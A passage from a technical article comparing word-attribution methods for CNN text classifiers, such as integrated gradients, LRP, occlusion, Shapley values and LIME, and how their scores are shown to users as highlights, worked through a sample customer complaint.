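In the complaint, integrated gradients of the logit difference from a zero baseline are again −1.0, −0.2, +2.0 and +1.0. Without biases, halving every word vector halves every n-gram score, so max-pooling selects the same n-grams at every point on the path. The gradient is therefore constant, and its average equals the gradient at the end of the path. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves this for any network in which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies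 the output by the same number. ReLU and max-pooling preserve that property, but biases do not.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output itself among the inputs. It starts with the logit of one class and passes it down layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what the unit contributed. Under the epsilon rule, unit i receives

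Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ ± ε) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times its weight to unit j in the layer above, and Rⱼ is the relevance that unit j received. The small number ε has the same sign as the rest of the denominator and keeps the denominator away from zero. At the max-pooling layer, all the relevance goes to the n-gram that produced the maximum value.

Filter A receives the whole urgent logit of 3.0 and, as in the method of Cheng and colleagues, passes 2.0 to "not" and 1.0 to "paid". In the same way, the routine logit gives 1.0 to "refund" and 0.2 to "was". Subtracting the routine scores from the urgent ones gives the traced scores again, apart from a tiny effect of ε. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, but the user has to choose a rule for each type of layer and decide how to handle the biases.

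Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, stop the propagation at the pooled scores, which gives a score for each n-gram even if the network has hidden layers. They also object to calculating each input's share by dividing its weighted value by the sum. If a unit's weighted inputs are −3, 2, 1 and −1, their sum is −1 and the first input's share is −3/−1 = 3, so the input that lowered the sum most appears to support it most. They divide by the sum of the absolute values instead, which is 7 in this example and gives the first input a share of −0.43.

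The problem is narrower than their example suggests. If the propagation starts from the unit's value of −1, the first input receives 3 × (−1) = −3, which has the right sign. Signs go wrong when the propagation starts from a positive value, such as a probability, while the logit is negative, so starting from the logit is a simpler fix than altering the shares. The altered shares also no longer add up to one, so the word scores no longer add up to the logit.

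DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the text with its response to a reference text, which serves as the baseline. For a unit such as ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the slope with (change in output)/(change in input). The rest works like gradient times input, with the difference from the reference in place of the input. The reference requires one extra forward pass. A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels out, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out that DeepLIFT never gives it any importance. With a zero reference and no biases, DeepLIFT also returns the traced scores.

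### When the scores diverge

Suppose that filter A has a bias of −1.0. "Not paid" still wins, but its pooled score falls from 3.0 to 2.0. The methods now divide filter A's contribution differently:

| Method | not | paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| LRP, bias keeps its own share | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| LRP, bias spread evenly over the inputs | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
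| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| DeepLIFT, zero reference | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

Gradient times input overstates the two words' total by 1.0 because it leaves out the filter's negative bias. Integrated gradients gives each word two thirds of its slot score, because the filter is off for the first third of the path and on for the rest. With a positive bias, the two methods would agree, since the filter would stay on throughout. Splitting the bias evenly between the words corrects the total, but subtracts 0.5 from each word regardless of what the word is.

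Gradient times input can differ greatly from integrated gradients in deep networks. In three image classifiers with biases, Hesse and colleagues measured an average relative difference of 79% to 98% between the two. After they removed the biases and retrained, the difference was at most 1.2%, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. A text classifier with one layer of filters should show smaller differences. Still, a developer who hasn't trained one yet could try leaving the biases out, since a single backward pass would then give complete scores.

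Gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT agree from a zero baseline even with a hidden layer, provided its units use ReLU and have no biases. Biases in the hidden layer let units switch on or off along the path from baseline to input, and the methods then diverge. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful scores with sigmoid units, which give 0.5 for an input of zero. They also found that all the methods they tested gave equivalent results on movie reviews for a very shallow network, which behaved almost linearly.

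Changing the baseline changes what the scores mean. If the baseline for the original complaint is "was was was was", the logits are 0.3 for urgent and 0.8 for routine, a difference of −0.5. Integrated gradients now explain the change in this difference from −0.5 to 1.8, so the scores add up to 2.3. "Not" gets 1.9, "paid" 0.8 and "refund" −0.4, while "was" gets exactly zero because it equals its baseline. A tool that lets developers change the baseline should record which one produced each highlight.

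### LRP on newsgroup posts

Arras and colleagues trained CNNs to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories and explained the results with LRP. They set ε to 0.01, spread the biases evenly, and added up the scores of the 300 numbers in each word vector. The best network had 800 filters, each two words wide, and reached 80.19% accuracy. A support vector machine that counted words reached 80.10%, so they could compare the explanations of two almost equally accurate models.

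In a post about space, the network highlighted few words, most of them clearly related to the topic. Arras and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling. The network also gave a score to "weightlessness", a word absent from the training posts, because its pre-trained vector resembled those of words that did appear there. When Arras and colleagues scored the words of the same post as evidence for medicine, the support vector machine gave large scores to "the", "is" and "of", and scored "sickness" as evidence against that topic.

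Arras and colleagues conclude that the CNN is easier for people to understand. That may be so, but LRP did not cause the odd highlights. A linear support vector machine adds up one term per word, and LRP reports each term plus an equal share of the bias, so "the" did affect the score. They tested faithfulness separately by deleting words, and LRP did better than squared gradients.

Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, compared LRP with signed gradients on texts closer to the clerk's, including 64,821 complaints about financial products. They took 415 complaints that the network had correctly assigned to bank accounts and set the 150 highest-scoring dimensions of the word vectors to zero. Zeroing by LRP score did more damage, leaving 124 complaints correctly classified, compared with 402 for signed gradients. On negative Yelp reviews, however,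 zeroing 150 dimensions by either score did less damage than zeroing 150 at random.

### Deconvolution

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced deconvolution to show which parts of an image excite a filter. It sends a signal backwards much as the gradient does, but treats ReLU differently. If r is the signal arriving from above, the two rules are:

- Gradient: pass on r if the unit was on in the forward pass, otherwise 0.
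- Deconvolution: pass on max(r, 0), whether or not the unit was on.

Deconvolution also takes one backward pass, and the user chooses which filter or class to start from and how to add up each word's vector. In the complaint, the signal from the logit difference is +1 for filter A and −1 for filter B. Deconvolution drops the negative signal, so "refund" and "was" score zero. "Not" and "paid" get their plain gradients, which do not depend on the words themselves. For a one-layer text classifier, deconvolution therefore keeps the gradient's main weakness and also loses the counter-evidence.

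In *Explaining Sentiment Classification*, Rajwadi, Glackin and colleagues (2019) present a "deconvolution technique" for text and give decision support as a reason for it. Their method masks one word at a time and records how much the prediction changes, without propagating anything backward. The name probably comes from the 2013 work on images, which also covered parts of the picture to see how the output changed.

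The classifier built by Rajwadi and colleagues has three layers of filters and reached 90.5% accuracy on 25,000 movie reviews. For a review that began "What an amazing movie", the positive score was 0.991, and masking "amazing" lowered it only to 0.956. Such small changes are typical when the score is a probability close to one. Rajwadi and colleagues suggest that the method could be vital for justifying automated decisions, but they illustrated it with ten marked-up reviews and did not test whether it helped anyone decide.

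### Choosing a method

Recent comparisons concern language models and other architectures, not CNNs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used attribution scores to find tokens (words or pieces of words) that could be changed to correct 60 language model failures. Two variants of LRP led to a correction in every case, and a standard gradient method did so in 96.7% of cases. The gradient scores were more spread out, and corrections based on them required changing more tokens. The two LRP variants differed little.

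Integrated gradients are still a common baseline, for example in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026). *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that toolkits such as Captum make them easy to use. They are not always the most accurate method, however. *DeepFaith* (2025) reports that its own method outperformed them and its other baselines on movie reviews with two kinds of network.

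These results are a further reason to avoid plain gradients, but they provide little evidence about the other methods on a small CNN, where the differences are often due to biases. With one layer and no biases, gradient times input on the logit difference is exact and takes as little computation as any other method. With biases or a hidden layer, integrated gradients are the safer choice because the user can check the total, and a few hundred passes through such a small network take little time.

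Like direct tracing, these methods miss the effect of "not" on filter B. Even integrated gradients miss it, because all the word vectors scale up together from the zero baseline and "refund was" scores higher than "not paid" all along the path.

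## Scoring words by removing them

Removal methods reveal the effect of "not" on filter B by changing the complaint and running the network again. They need only the classifier's outputs, so they work with any network, including one whose weights the user cannot inspect. The computation they need depends on the number of model calls, where one call is one run of the classifier on one version of the text.

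### Occlusion

Occlusion masks one word at a time, as Rajwadi and colleagues did. Applied to S, the urgent logit minus the routine logit, it gives word t the score

aₜ = S(text) − S(text without word t)

A text of n words takes n + 1 calls. The simplest way to remove a word is to replace its vector with zeros, which gives the following for the complaint:

| Blanked word | Filter A | Filter B | S | Word's score |
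|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | |
| refund | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| was | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| not | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 | +2.2 |
| paid | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | +1.0 |

Three of the scores match direct tracing, but "not" gets 2.2 instead of 2.0. Without "not", filter B switches from "refund was" to the window that holds "paid", which now scores 1.4. Tracing and gradients missed this effect, which adds 0.2 to the score for "not" and makes the four scores add up to 2.0, although S is 1.8.

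### What to put in the word's place

Deleting a word closes the gap and creates pairs that the customer never wrote. Without "not", the complaint reads "refund was paid", filter B scores 2.0 for "was paid", and "not" gets 2.7. Without "paid", the text ends in "not", so no window starts with "not". Filter A drops to 0.5 and "paid" gets 2.5, mostly for an effect that belongs to "not". The four scores under deletion are −1.1, −0.7, +2.7 and +2.5.

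Replacing a word's vector with zeros keeps the other words in place. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) does this by multiplying the vector by zero inside the network, which avoids adding a special blank to the vocabulary. But both deleting a word and replacing it with a fixed blank can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data (*Finding Structure in Language Models*, 2024).

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain that if a blank never occurred in training, the network's response to it, and therefore the word scores, depend partly on the network's random initial weights. This is a problem because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. A one-layer CNN without biases is less vulnerable than most networks because a zero vector adds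 nothing to any filter's score, but it may still not have been trained on texts with blanks.

The usual symptom is a high score for a word or mark that should not matter. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Blanking the second comma lowered this to 0.890. Their remedy is to try likely substitutes and average the predictions:

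P(class | text without word t) = Σᵥ P(class | text with v at t) × q(v | other words)

Here q is the probability that BERT assigns to v in that position. The word's score is the log-odds of the original prediction minus the log-odds of this average. For two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the logits, multiplied by a constant if the logarithm has base 2.

In 500 explanations of movie-review predictions, words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.175 on average when replaced with zero vectors and 0.053 when replaced with substitutes. Part of that drop may reflect lower scores for all words, because the substitutes include the original word. Suppose BERT gives "not" a probability of 0.6 in "refund was … paid" and the other 0.4 to a word that scores zero everywhere. The average probability of urgent is then 0.68, and the score of "not" falls from 2.2 to about 1.07. A decisive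 word gets a low score if the rest of the sentence makes it predictable. The method also takes a lot of computation, since BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries. Kim, Yi and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001, but each remaining candidate still requires a model call.

Hase and colleagues prefer to change the training. They add a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its words removed and the label unchanged, so the model learns to handle missing words. This lowered their transformer models' accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. A team that trains its own small CNN could do the same with little computation, but it would have to use the retrained network for predictions as well as explanations.

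### Shapley values

Occlusion tests each word only in the company of all the others. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average its effect over every subset T of the other words:

φₜ = (1/n) × Σ_T [S(T with t) − S(T)] / C(n − 1, |T|)

S(T) is the score when only the words in T remain, |T| is the number of words in T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of subsets of that size. One would get the same average by adding the words to a blank text in every possible order and recording how much the score changes when the word in question is added.

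Like integrated gradients, Shapley values are complete, here with the blank text as the baseline. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) favours them partly for this reason, and partly because words that always have the same effect get the same score and a word that never has any effect gets zero. However, an exact calculation takes 2ⁿ calls for a text of n words, which is 16 for the complaint but more than a billion for a text of 30 words.

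### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard version for text:

1. For each new copy of the text, draw a number s between 1 and d, the number of distinct words, then delete s randomly chosen words wherever they occur.
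2. Run the classifier on every copy, 5,000 by default, and record the probability of the class.
3. Give each copy the weight π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), where the bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default.
4. Choose the coefficients β that minimise Σ π × (probability − β₀ − Σ βₜzₜ)², plus a small penalty on large coefficients. Here zₜ is 1 if word t is present in the copy and 0 if not.

The coefficient βₜ is the word's score. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to a fixed number of words. In a text of four distinct words, a copy has a weight of 0.87 if it lacks one word, 0.50 if it lacks two, and 0.14 if it lacks three.

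A simplified version is easier to compare with the other methods. It drops the distance weights, uses zero vectors, explains the logit difference, and fits the line to all 16 subsets of the complaint once each.

| Word | Direct tracing | Occlusion | Shapley values | Unweighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| was | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| not | +2.0 | +2.2 | +2.27 | +2.35 |
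| paid | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.47 | +0.55 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The score for "paid" falls by about half in the last two columns because the word on its own counts toward routine, adding 1.0 to filter A but 1.4 to filter B. It adds 1.0 to S in every subset that contains "not", and between −0.4 and +0.4 in the others. The score for "refund" moves closer to zero because the word has no effect when "paid" is present without "not", since filter B then takes its maximum from "paid" either way.

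All of these columns are correct, but they measure different things. Direct tracing divides up the score the network computed, and occlusion measures how the score changes when one word is removed from this complaint. The other two columns give a word's average effect across many versions of the text with words missing, most of which no customer would write. A clerk who reads "paid: +0.47" as a statement about the complaint on the screen would be misled.

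*Explaining by Removing* shows that the three removal methods are the same linear fit with different weights. Occlusion results if only the full text and the copies that lack one word count. Equal weights for all subsets give Banzhaf values, a measure first used for voting power, as *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves. Shapley values require the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, |T|) × |T| × (n − |T|)]

This weight is infinite for the blank text and the full one, so the fitted line must match the classifier's output on both exactly. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) uses the same regression to estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. Newer estimators fit curves to the sample instead of straight lines, according to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026).

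### Where removal scores fail

Occlusion can give repeated evidence too little credit. Suppose the customer writes "refund was not paid not paid". Filter A scores 3.0 for either copy of "not paid", so its maximum stays at 3.0 when only one copy is blanked. Occlusion therefore gives each "paid" zero and each "not" 0.2, while "refund" keeps its −1.0. A display of these scores would show almost nothing in favour of urgent. The scores total −0.8 although the text's S is 1.8, which is a warning sign. Blanking both copies together confirms the problem, because S then falls to −0.8. LIME avoids this case by deleting every instance of a word at once, but "not paid" and "unpaid" in the same text could still mask each other's effect.

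LIME generates its copies at random, so a second run can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but later tests found less stability. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a table of breast cancer data, with 1,000 samples per run and five features per explanation. Only three features were selected consistently. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) varied the number of samples between 1,000 and 7,000 for three transformer classifiers. Average similarity to the explanations from 5,000 samples fell by 16% to 28.5%, depending on the dataset.

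*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing the random seed to make LIME repeatable, but this only hides the noise from the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) repeated the run for a newsgroup document and counted how often each word appeared among the top few, which is more informative. More samples also help, but they don't determine which bandwidth to use. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

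A line cannot represent interactions between words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME may have no faithful explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even near the text. For example, in the small fit above, the line predicts an S of about +0.2 (urgent) for "paid" alone, but the network returns −0.4. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the line fits the sampled copies and showing the result to the user.

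Burger and colleagues found the largest differences on longer texts. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee that LIME's coefficients converge requires the number of samples to grow with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. That is a worst case, but on a review with 35 distinct words, 100 runs at the default settings agreed well with their theory. Occlusion remains practical on long texts, though repeated evidence becomes more likely. Removing whole sentences first can help. For a letter of 20 sentences, the program can identify the sentences that matter with 21 calls to the classifier, then remove words only within those sentences.

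### Necessary and sufficient n-grams

The clerk can't tell from a list of scores which words determined the classification. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze define two kinds of n-gram set for one-dimensional CNNs, the type of network described so far. They switch off an n-gram by setting to zero the pooled scores of all the filters that selected it.

- An n-gram that supports the predicted class is necessary if switching it off changes the class.
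- A set of supporting n-grams is sufficient if the class stays the same when all other supporting n-grams are off.

Both tests keep the counter-evidence switched on. Otherwise, almost any supporting n-gram would be sufficient, since nothing would oppose it. A program can find a small sufficient set by switching off supporting n-grams, starting with the weakest, and stopping just before the class changes.

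In the complaint, "not paid" is sufficient because it outweighs "refund was" by 3.0 to 1.2, and necessary because the network returns "routine" without it. Some other texts have no necessary n-gram. In a network that predicts the type of answer to a question, "how tall" was sufficient to classify "How tall is the building?" as asking for a number, but it was not necessary because other n-grams could replace it.

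The sets can also expose a fault in a classifier. A sentiment network, trained on 2,250 sentences, classified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, with "not" as a necessary feature. When Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze removed "not", the network classified the rest as positive, and "very realistic" was both necessary and sufficient.

Switching off a filter differs from removing words, because a filter whose best n-gram is removed normally uses the next best. In "refund was not paid not paid", switching off filter A changes the class, so the method labels the winning copy of "not paid" as necessary. But the network would still have returned urgent if the customer had left that copy out. A tool that shows clerks the message "without these words, the result would be different" should blank the words and run the network again. In the original complaint, this test finds only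 one necessary word, "not".

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze also compared their n-gram scores with LIME's and found similar distributions over the words of two sentences. LIME gave a low score to "can", which no filter had selected. They cite this as an advantage of examining the network's internals. They are right about the original text, but LIME's score may reflect copies with other words removed, in which a filter did select "can".

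### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the user wants to know, what the network looks like and how many runs are affordable.

| Question | Method | Suitable networks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words produced this score? | Direct tracing | CNNs with one linear layer after max-pooling | One forward pass |
| The same, with a hidden layer | Integrated gradients | Networks with accessible gradients | Usually 20 to 300 passes |
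| What if this word were missing? | Occlusion | Any | n + 1 calls |
| What does each word add on average, with scores that sum to S? | Shapley values | Any | 2ⁿ calls, or a sample |
| Which words matter across damaged copies? | LIME | Any | 5,000 calls by default |
| Which n-grams settle the class? | Necessary and sufficient sets | CNNs with max-pooling | One forward pass, then reruns of the last layers |

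For a one-layer CNN, direct tracing is the natural basis for a display, and occlusion with zero vectors is a way to check it that takes little compute. Where the two disagree, either a filter has switched to another window or the same evidence appears more than once in the text, and a developer may want to look at both.

When only the outputs are available, occlusion is the best starting point because it needs few model calls and its scores are easy to explain. If a text is likely to repeat the same evidence, Shapley values are worth the extra calls. For texts of up to 12 words, the exact calculation takes at most 4,096 calls, fewer than LIME's default, and involves no random sampling. LIME is more useful for longer texts, provided that its top words stay the same over a few repeated runs. It also did best when Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people to guess the predicted class from the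 selected words alone, but that task tests readability rather than faithfulness.

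## Turning scores into something a user sees

Direct tracing gives the words in "refund was not paid" scores of −1.0, −0.2, +2.0 and +1.0. The clerk sees these scores as coloured text, and the designer has to decide how to colour it. Two reasonable designs suggest different reasons for the same prediction. The percentages give the strength of each colour relative to the strongest mark in the text.

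| Design | refund | was | not | paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, one colour, darker for larger scores of either sign | 50% | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| Whole n-grams, one colour per class | routine, 40% | routine, 40% | urgent, 100% | urgent, 100% |

With the first design, the clerk will probably think the word "refund" helped classify the complaint as urgent, although it counted against that class. The second design avoids this mistake but brings back the puzzling mark on "refund was".

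### Choosing the marks

A mark on "not" alone is accurate, but users wouldn't accept "not" as a reason. N-grams keep the phrase together, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that they read better than single words for LRP and DeepLIFT. The colour should also fill the spaces between the words. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) describes a participant who saw a dark mark on "it" in "took care of it" and assumed that the model had scored "it" separately, because the spaces had no colour.

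An n-gram can also support competing classes. In "refund was paid", both filters keep "was paid", which adds 1.1 to the urgent logit and 2.0 to the routine one. A tool that colours the pair by its net score of −0.9 hides the pair's support for urgent.

Showing a fixed number of marks, such as three, highlights weak evidence in some texts and omits real evidence in others. Purity thresholds remove accidental n-grams, and marking can stop at a small set of words that is sufficient for the prediction, here "not paid" alone.

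One colour is enough if the tool marks only evidence for the predicted class. If it also marks counter-evidence, it needs a second colour to avoid repeating the mistake in the first design. Blue and orange are safer than red and green, which many colour-blind users cannot tell apart.

Shading words by their scores preserves differences in strength, but some of Schuff and colleagues' participants described very pale words as having no colour at all. In practice, shading therefore has an implicit cut-off, which depends on the reader and the screen. An explicit cut-off with two or three distinct shades above it is more predictable, but a word just below the cut-off looks as irrelevant as one that scored zero.

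With two classes, a word's contribution to the difference between the logits shows which class it supports. For more classes, Winkler and Vogelsang assign each class a colour and give each word the colour of the class it influences most, with a stronger colour for more influence. A word that supports two classes almost equally then appears to support only one.

Contrasting two classes is often clearer. For example, Winkler and Vogelsang's tool warns engineers when the label they gave a sentence differs from the network's prediction. An engineer who gets this warning wants to know why the network predicted its label rather than theirs, so the explanation should compare those two classes.

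Leaving out counter-evidence, the words that count against the prediction, makes a close case look clear. The omission matters less when the probability is near one, so a tool could show counter-evidence only below some level of confidence, or when the clerk asks. If the tool hides it by default, the screen should include a note that it is hidden, because a clerk may otherwise take the missing second colour to mean that nothing counted against the prediction.

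Highlights divide a score among words but are a poor guide to its size, so the tool should also display the probability beside the text. The highlights and the probability are related, however. Winkler and Vogelsang decided which words ought to matter in each test text, then compared their choice with the highlights. The two matched perfectly for 57% of the sentences from automotive specifications and 32% of the movie reviews. In 16% of the specification sentences, the highlights included none of the expected words.

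Matches were better when the predicted probability was above 95%. Winkler and Vogelsang judged their own method, so the percentages are rough. Still, strange highlights may signal a doubtful prediction, and showing a clerk the probability gives that warning more directly.

### Putting the scores on a scale

A program has to convert scores into colour strengths. The simplest way is to divide each text's scores by the largest score in that text, but this makes weak predictions look strong. Suppose another customer writes "parcel came late again", and each word scores a tenth of its counterpart in the first complaint. The program would still give both complaints the same colours.

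| Complaint | Word scores | Probability of urgent | Strongest mark, own scale | Strongest mark, common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund was not paid | −1.0, −0.2, +2.0, +1.0 | 0.86 | 100% | 100% |
| parcel came late again | −0.10, −0.02, +0.20, +0.10 | 0.54 | 100% | 10% |

When each complaint is coloured on its own scale, the second has the same pattern of colours as the first, although the network gave the classes nearly equal probabilities for it. The common scale divides the scores in both complaints by 2.0, the largest score in the collection. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) also used a common scale in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, dividing every score by the highest they had observed, 0.405.

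A common scale, however, is sensitive to extreme scores. If one unusual text contains a word with a score of 20, "not" drops to 10% of full colour and readers may overlook it. Developers can limit this effect by setting full colour at, say, the 99th percentile of scores on a sample of texts and showing all higher scores in full colour too.

Another mistake is to stretch the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For the first complaint, this gives 0 for "refund", 0.27 for "was", 1 for "not" and 0.67 for "paid". "Refund", the strongest evidence against urgent, then gets no colour, while "was" is marked as evidence for urgent despite its negative score. A word that scored zero would get a third of the full colour. Dividing each score by the largest absolute value instead leaves words that scored zero uncoloured.

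### How readers misjudge the shading

Schuff and colleagues tested whether people's reading of a highlight depends on anything besides its colour. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from reviews and coloured the words at random. For one word in each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. Because the colours were random, a statistical model could separate their effect from that of the word itself.

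Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the highlights. But at the same colour strength, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. They were also lower in longer sentences and rose gradually during the session. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings too, which suggests that participants were partly reporting their own view of which words were important. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they saw no reason for it to matter.

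People also gave the same shade less weight when other words in the sentence were darker. This limits how much a common scale can help, because "late" is still the darkest word in "parcel came late again" even at 10%. This is another reason to print the probability.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 new participants and integrated gradients in place of random scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three experiments, but the other effects were less consistent. Sentence length, for example, had no significant effect with integrated gradients. The word-length result suggests a clerk reading the complaint may underrate "not", which is the most important word and one of the shortest.

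In the follow-up on neighbouring words, Jacovi and colleagues asked the same question about words in Wikipedia sentences. 64 people rated sentences with random colours. A word with a medium shade, such as "York", seemed more important if "New", to its left, was darker. But a dark neighbour on either side made the word seem less important if the two were unrelated.

Another 36 people saw scores for a transformer from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Neighbouring words again sometimes pulled ratings towards their own strength and sometimes pushed them away, but within phrases the effects now came from the word on the right. A designer therefore can't predict which way a neighbour will shift a reader's judgement, or correct for it. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should use single words. Marking "not paid" as one block at least removes the comparison between its two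 words.

Schuff and colleagues also tried two corrections:

- **Colour correction** used the results of the first experiment to predict how important each word would seem, then darkened words that readers were likely to underrate and lightened those they were likely to overrate. It removed the drift over the session, but replaced the word-length effect with a different one that was just as distorting.
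- **Bar charts** placed a bar of fixed width above each word, with its height showing the score. They removed the effect of word length, presumably because long words no longer had a larger coloured area.

Neither correction removed most of the other effects. Even with bars, which have a visible top and bottom to measure against, darker words elsewhere in the sentence still influenced ratings. Bars also take up space and would be tiring in a long letter, but they are worth trying for short complaints. These experiments measured ratings of importance, so they don't show whether better-calibrated ratings lead to better decisions.

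### Marks without reasons

A reader who judges every shade correctly may still not understand why the word matters. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied this problem with explanations of why a product review is fake or genuine. They first interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews. The interviewees mentioned contradictions, excessive detail, a promotional tone and a lack of balance between good and bad points, few of which show up in single words.

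Naveed and colleagues then had ChatGPT write explanations based on such signs, and compared them with word highlights computed by LRP for a separate classifier. They recruited 192 people online and kept the 166 who passed all attention checks. Each person saw six reviews with both explanations side by side and rated which was better on a scale from −2 (highlights) to +2 (written text). On average, participants rated the written text better on all six measures, with mean scores from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction.

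In their comments, most participants called the highlights confusing or arbitrary, although a few valued their speed. Participants asked for fewer, more targeted highlights, with notes on why the words mattered. Some also suggested combining a short written explanation with selected highlights.

The study did not measure any effect on performance. Its score of 1.20 for "decision support" comes from participants' responses to statements such as that the explanation helped them make a better decision. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not have shown whether its fluent explanations would lead people to accept a wrong answer. That risk is real because the prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". Five of the six measures were so closely correlated that they reflect little more than an overall preference.

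The comparison also put the highlights at a disadvantage in other ways. Naveed and colleagues point out that fake and genuine reviews share much of their vocabulary, so highlighting words suits this task less well than tasks with distinctive words. Highlights may work better on complaints, which contain more distinctive phrases such as "not paid".

The requested notes would still be useful for a CNN, because they can come from the network itself. Beside "not paid", the tool could list other n-grams that passed the same filter's threshold, such as "never refunded". The list would show the clerk what the filter responds to, without using another model to make up a reason.

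### Highlighting what helps the decision

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, start from what the person needs to know, whereas all the displays so far start from what the classifier used. In their mathematical model, a program has access to all the features of a case and reveals at most k of them, without giving a prediction. The person guesses the rest and then acts. The program selects the features to make the resulting error as small as possible.

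The best choice of features to reveal depends on how the reader interprets the selection. A naive reader learns only from the revealed values, while a sophisticated reader also considers why the program chose them. Suppose one feature is 0 or 1, another is 0 or 99, and all four combinations are equally likely. The program reveals the small feature if their sum is odd and the large one if it is even. A sophisticated reader who sees either value can work out the other, because the choice of feature shows whether the sum is odd or even.

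A naive reader who sees only the small feature guesses 49.5 for the large one, and the average squared error over all cases is 1,225.25. If the program always revealed the large feature, the error would be 0.25. Guo and Spiess also prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is computationally hard in general, and they recommend designing for naive readers.

For naive readers and independent yes-or-no features, the best rule is to reveal the biggest surprises. If feature i is present in a share pᵢ of cases, the reader's guess for it is pᵢ, so the program should reveal the k features with the largest values of

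(xᵢ − pᵢ)²

where xᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not.

When features are related, revealing more of them can make a reader's guesses worse. Suppose a complaint is equally likely to concern a late parcel, a missing refund or neither, and this one concerns neither. A reader who learns only that no parcel was late raises the probability of a missing refund from 1/3 to 1/2, and the total squared error across the two features rises from 2/9 to 1/4.

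Guo and Spiess illustrated the theory with data on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area and a simulated naive reader. They set the error at 1 when the program revealed nothing. Revealing the ten features chosen as best for homes in general lowered it to 0.39, and choosing ten separately for each home lowered it to 0.16. Revealing all 43 features gave an error of 0.24, which was worse than revealing the ten chosen for each home.

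The simulation involved no texts or human participants. It also gave the program an advantage that a complaint classifier lacks, because the program had access to the home's reported value when selecting features, and that value was part of what the reader had to estimate. A classifier has no access to the correct class, so it would have to select words based on its own prediction. If that prediction were wrong, the selected words would steer the clerk towards the wrong class.

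The theory also assumes that the reader sees only the revealed features, but a clerk can read the whole complaint. It fits best when the text is long or the clerk is in a hurry and reads only the marked words.

Marking the words that would most help the user decide can conflict with showing which words the model used. In "refund was not paid twice", the decisive word "twice" scored zero. Suppose "not paid" occurs in 80% of the complaints the network calls urgent and "twice" in 2%. Their surprise values are 0.04 and 0.96, so a program that could mark only one of them would choose "twice". The clerk would then be more likely to catch the error, but would wrongly think the network had used the word.

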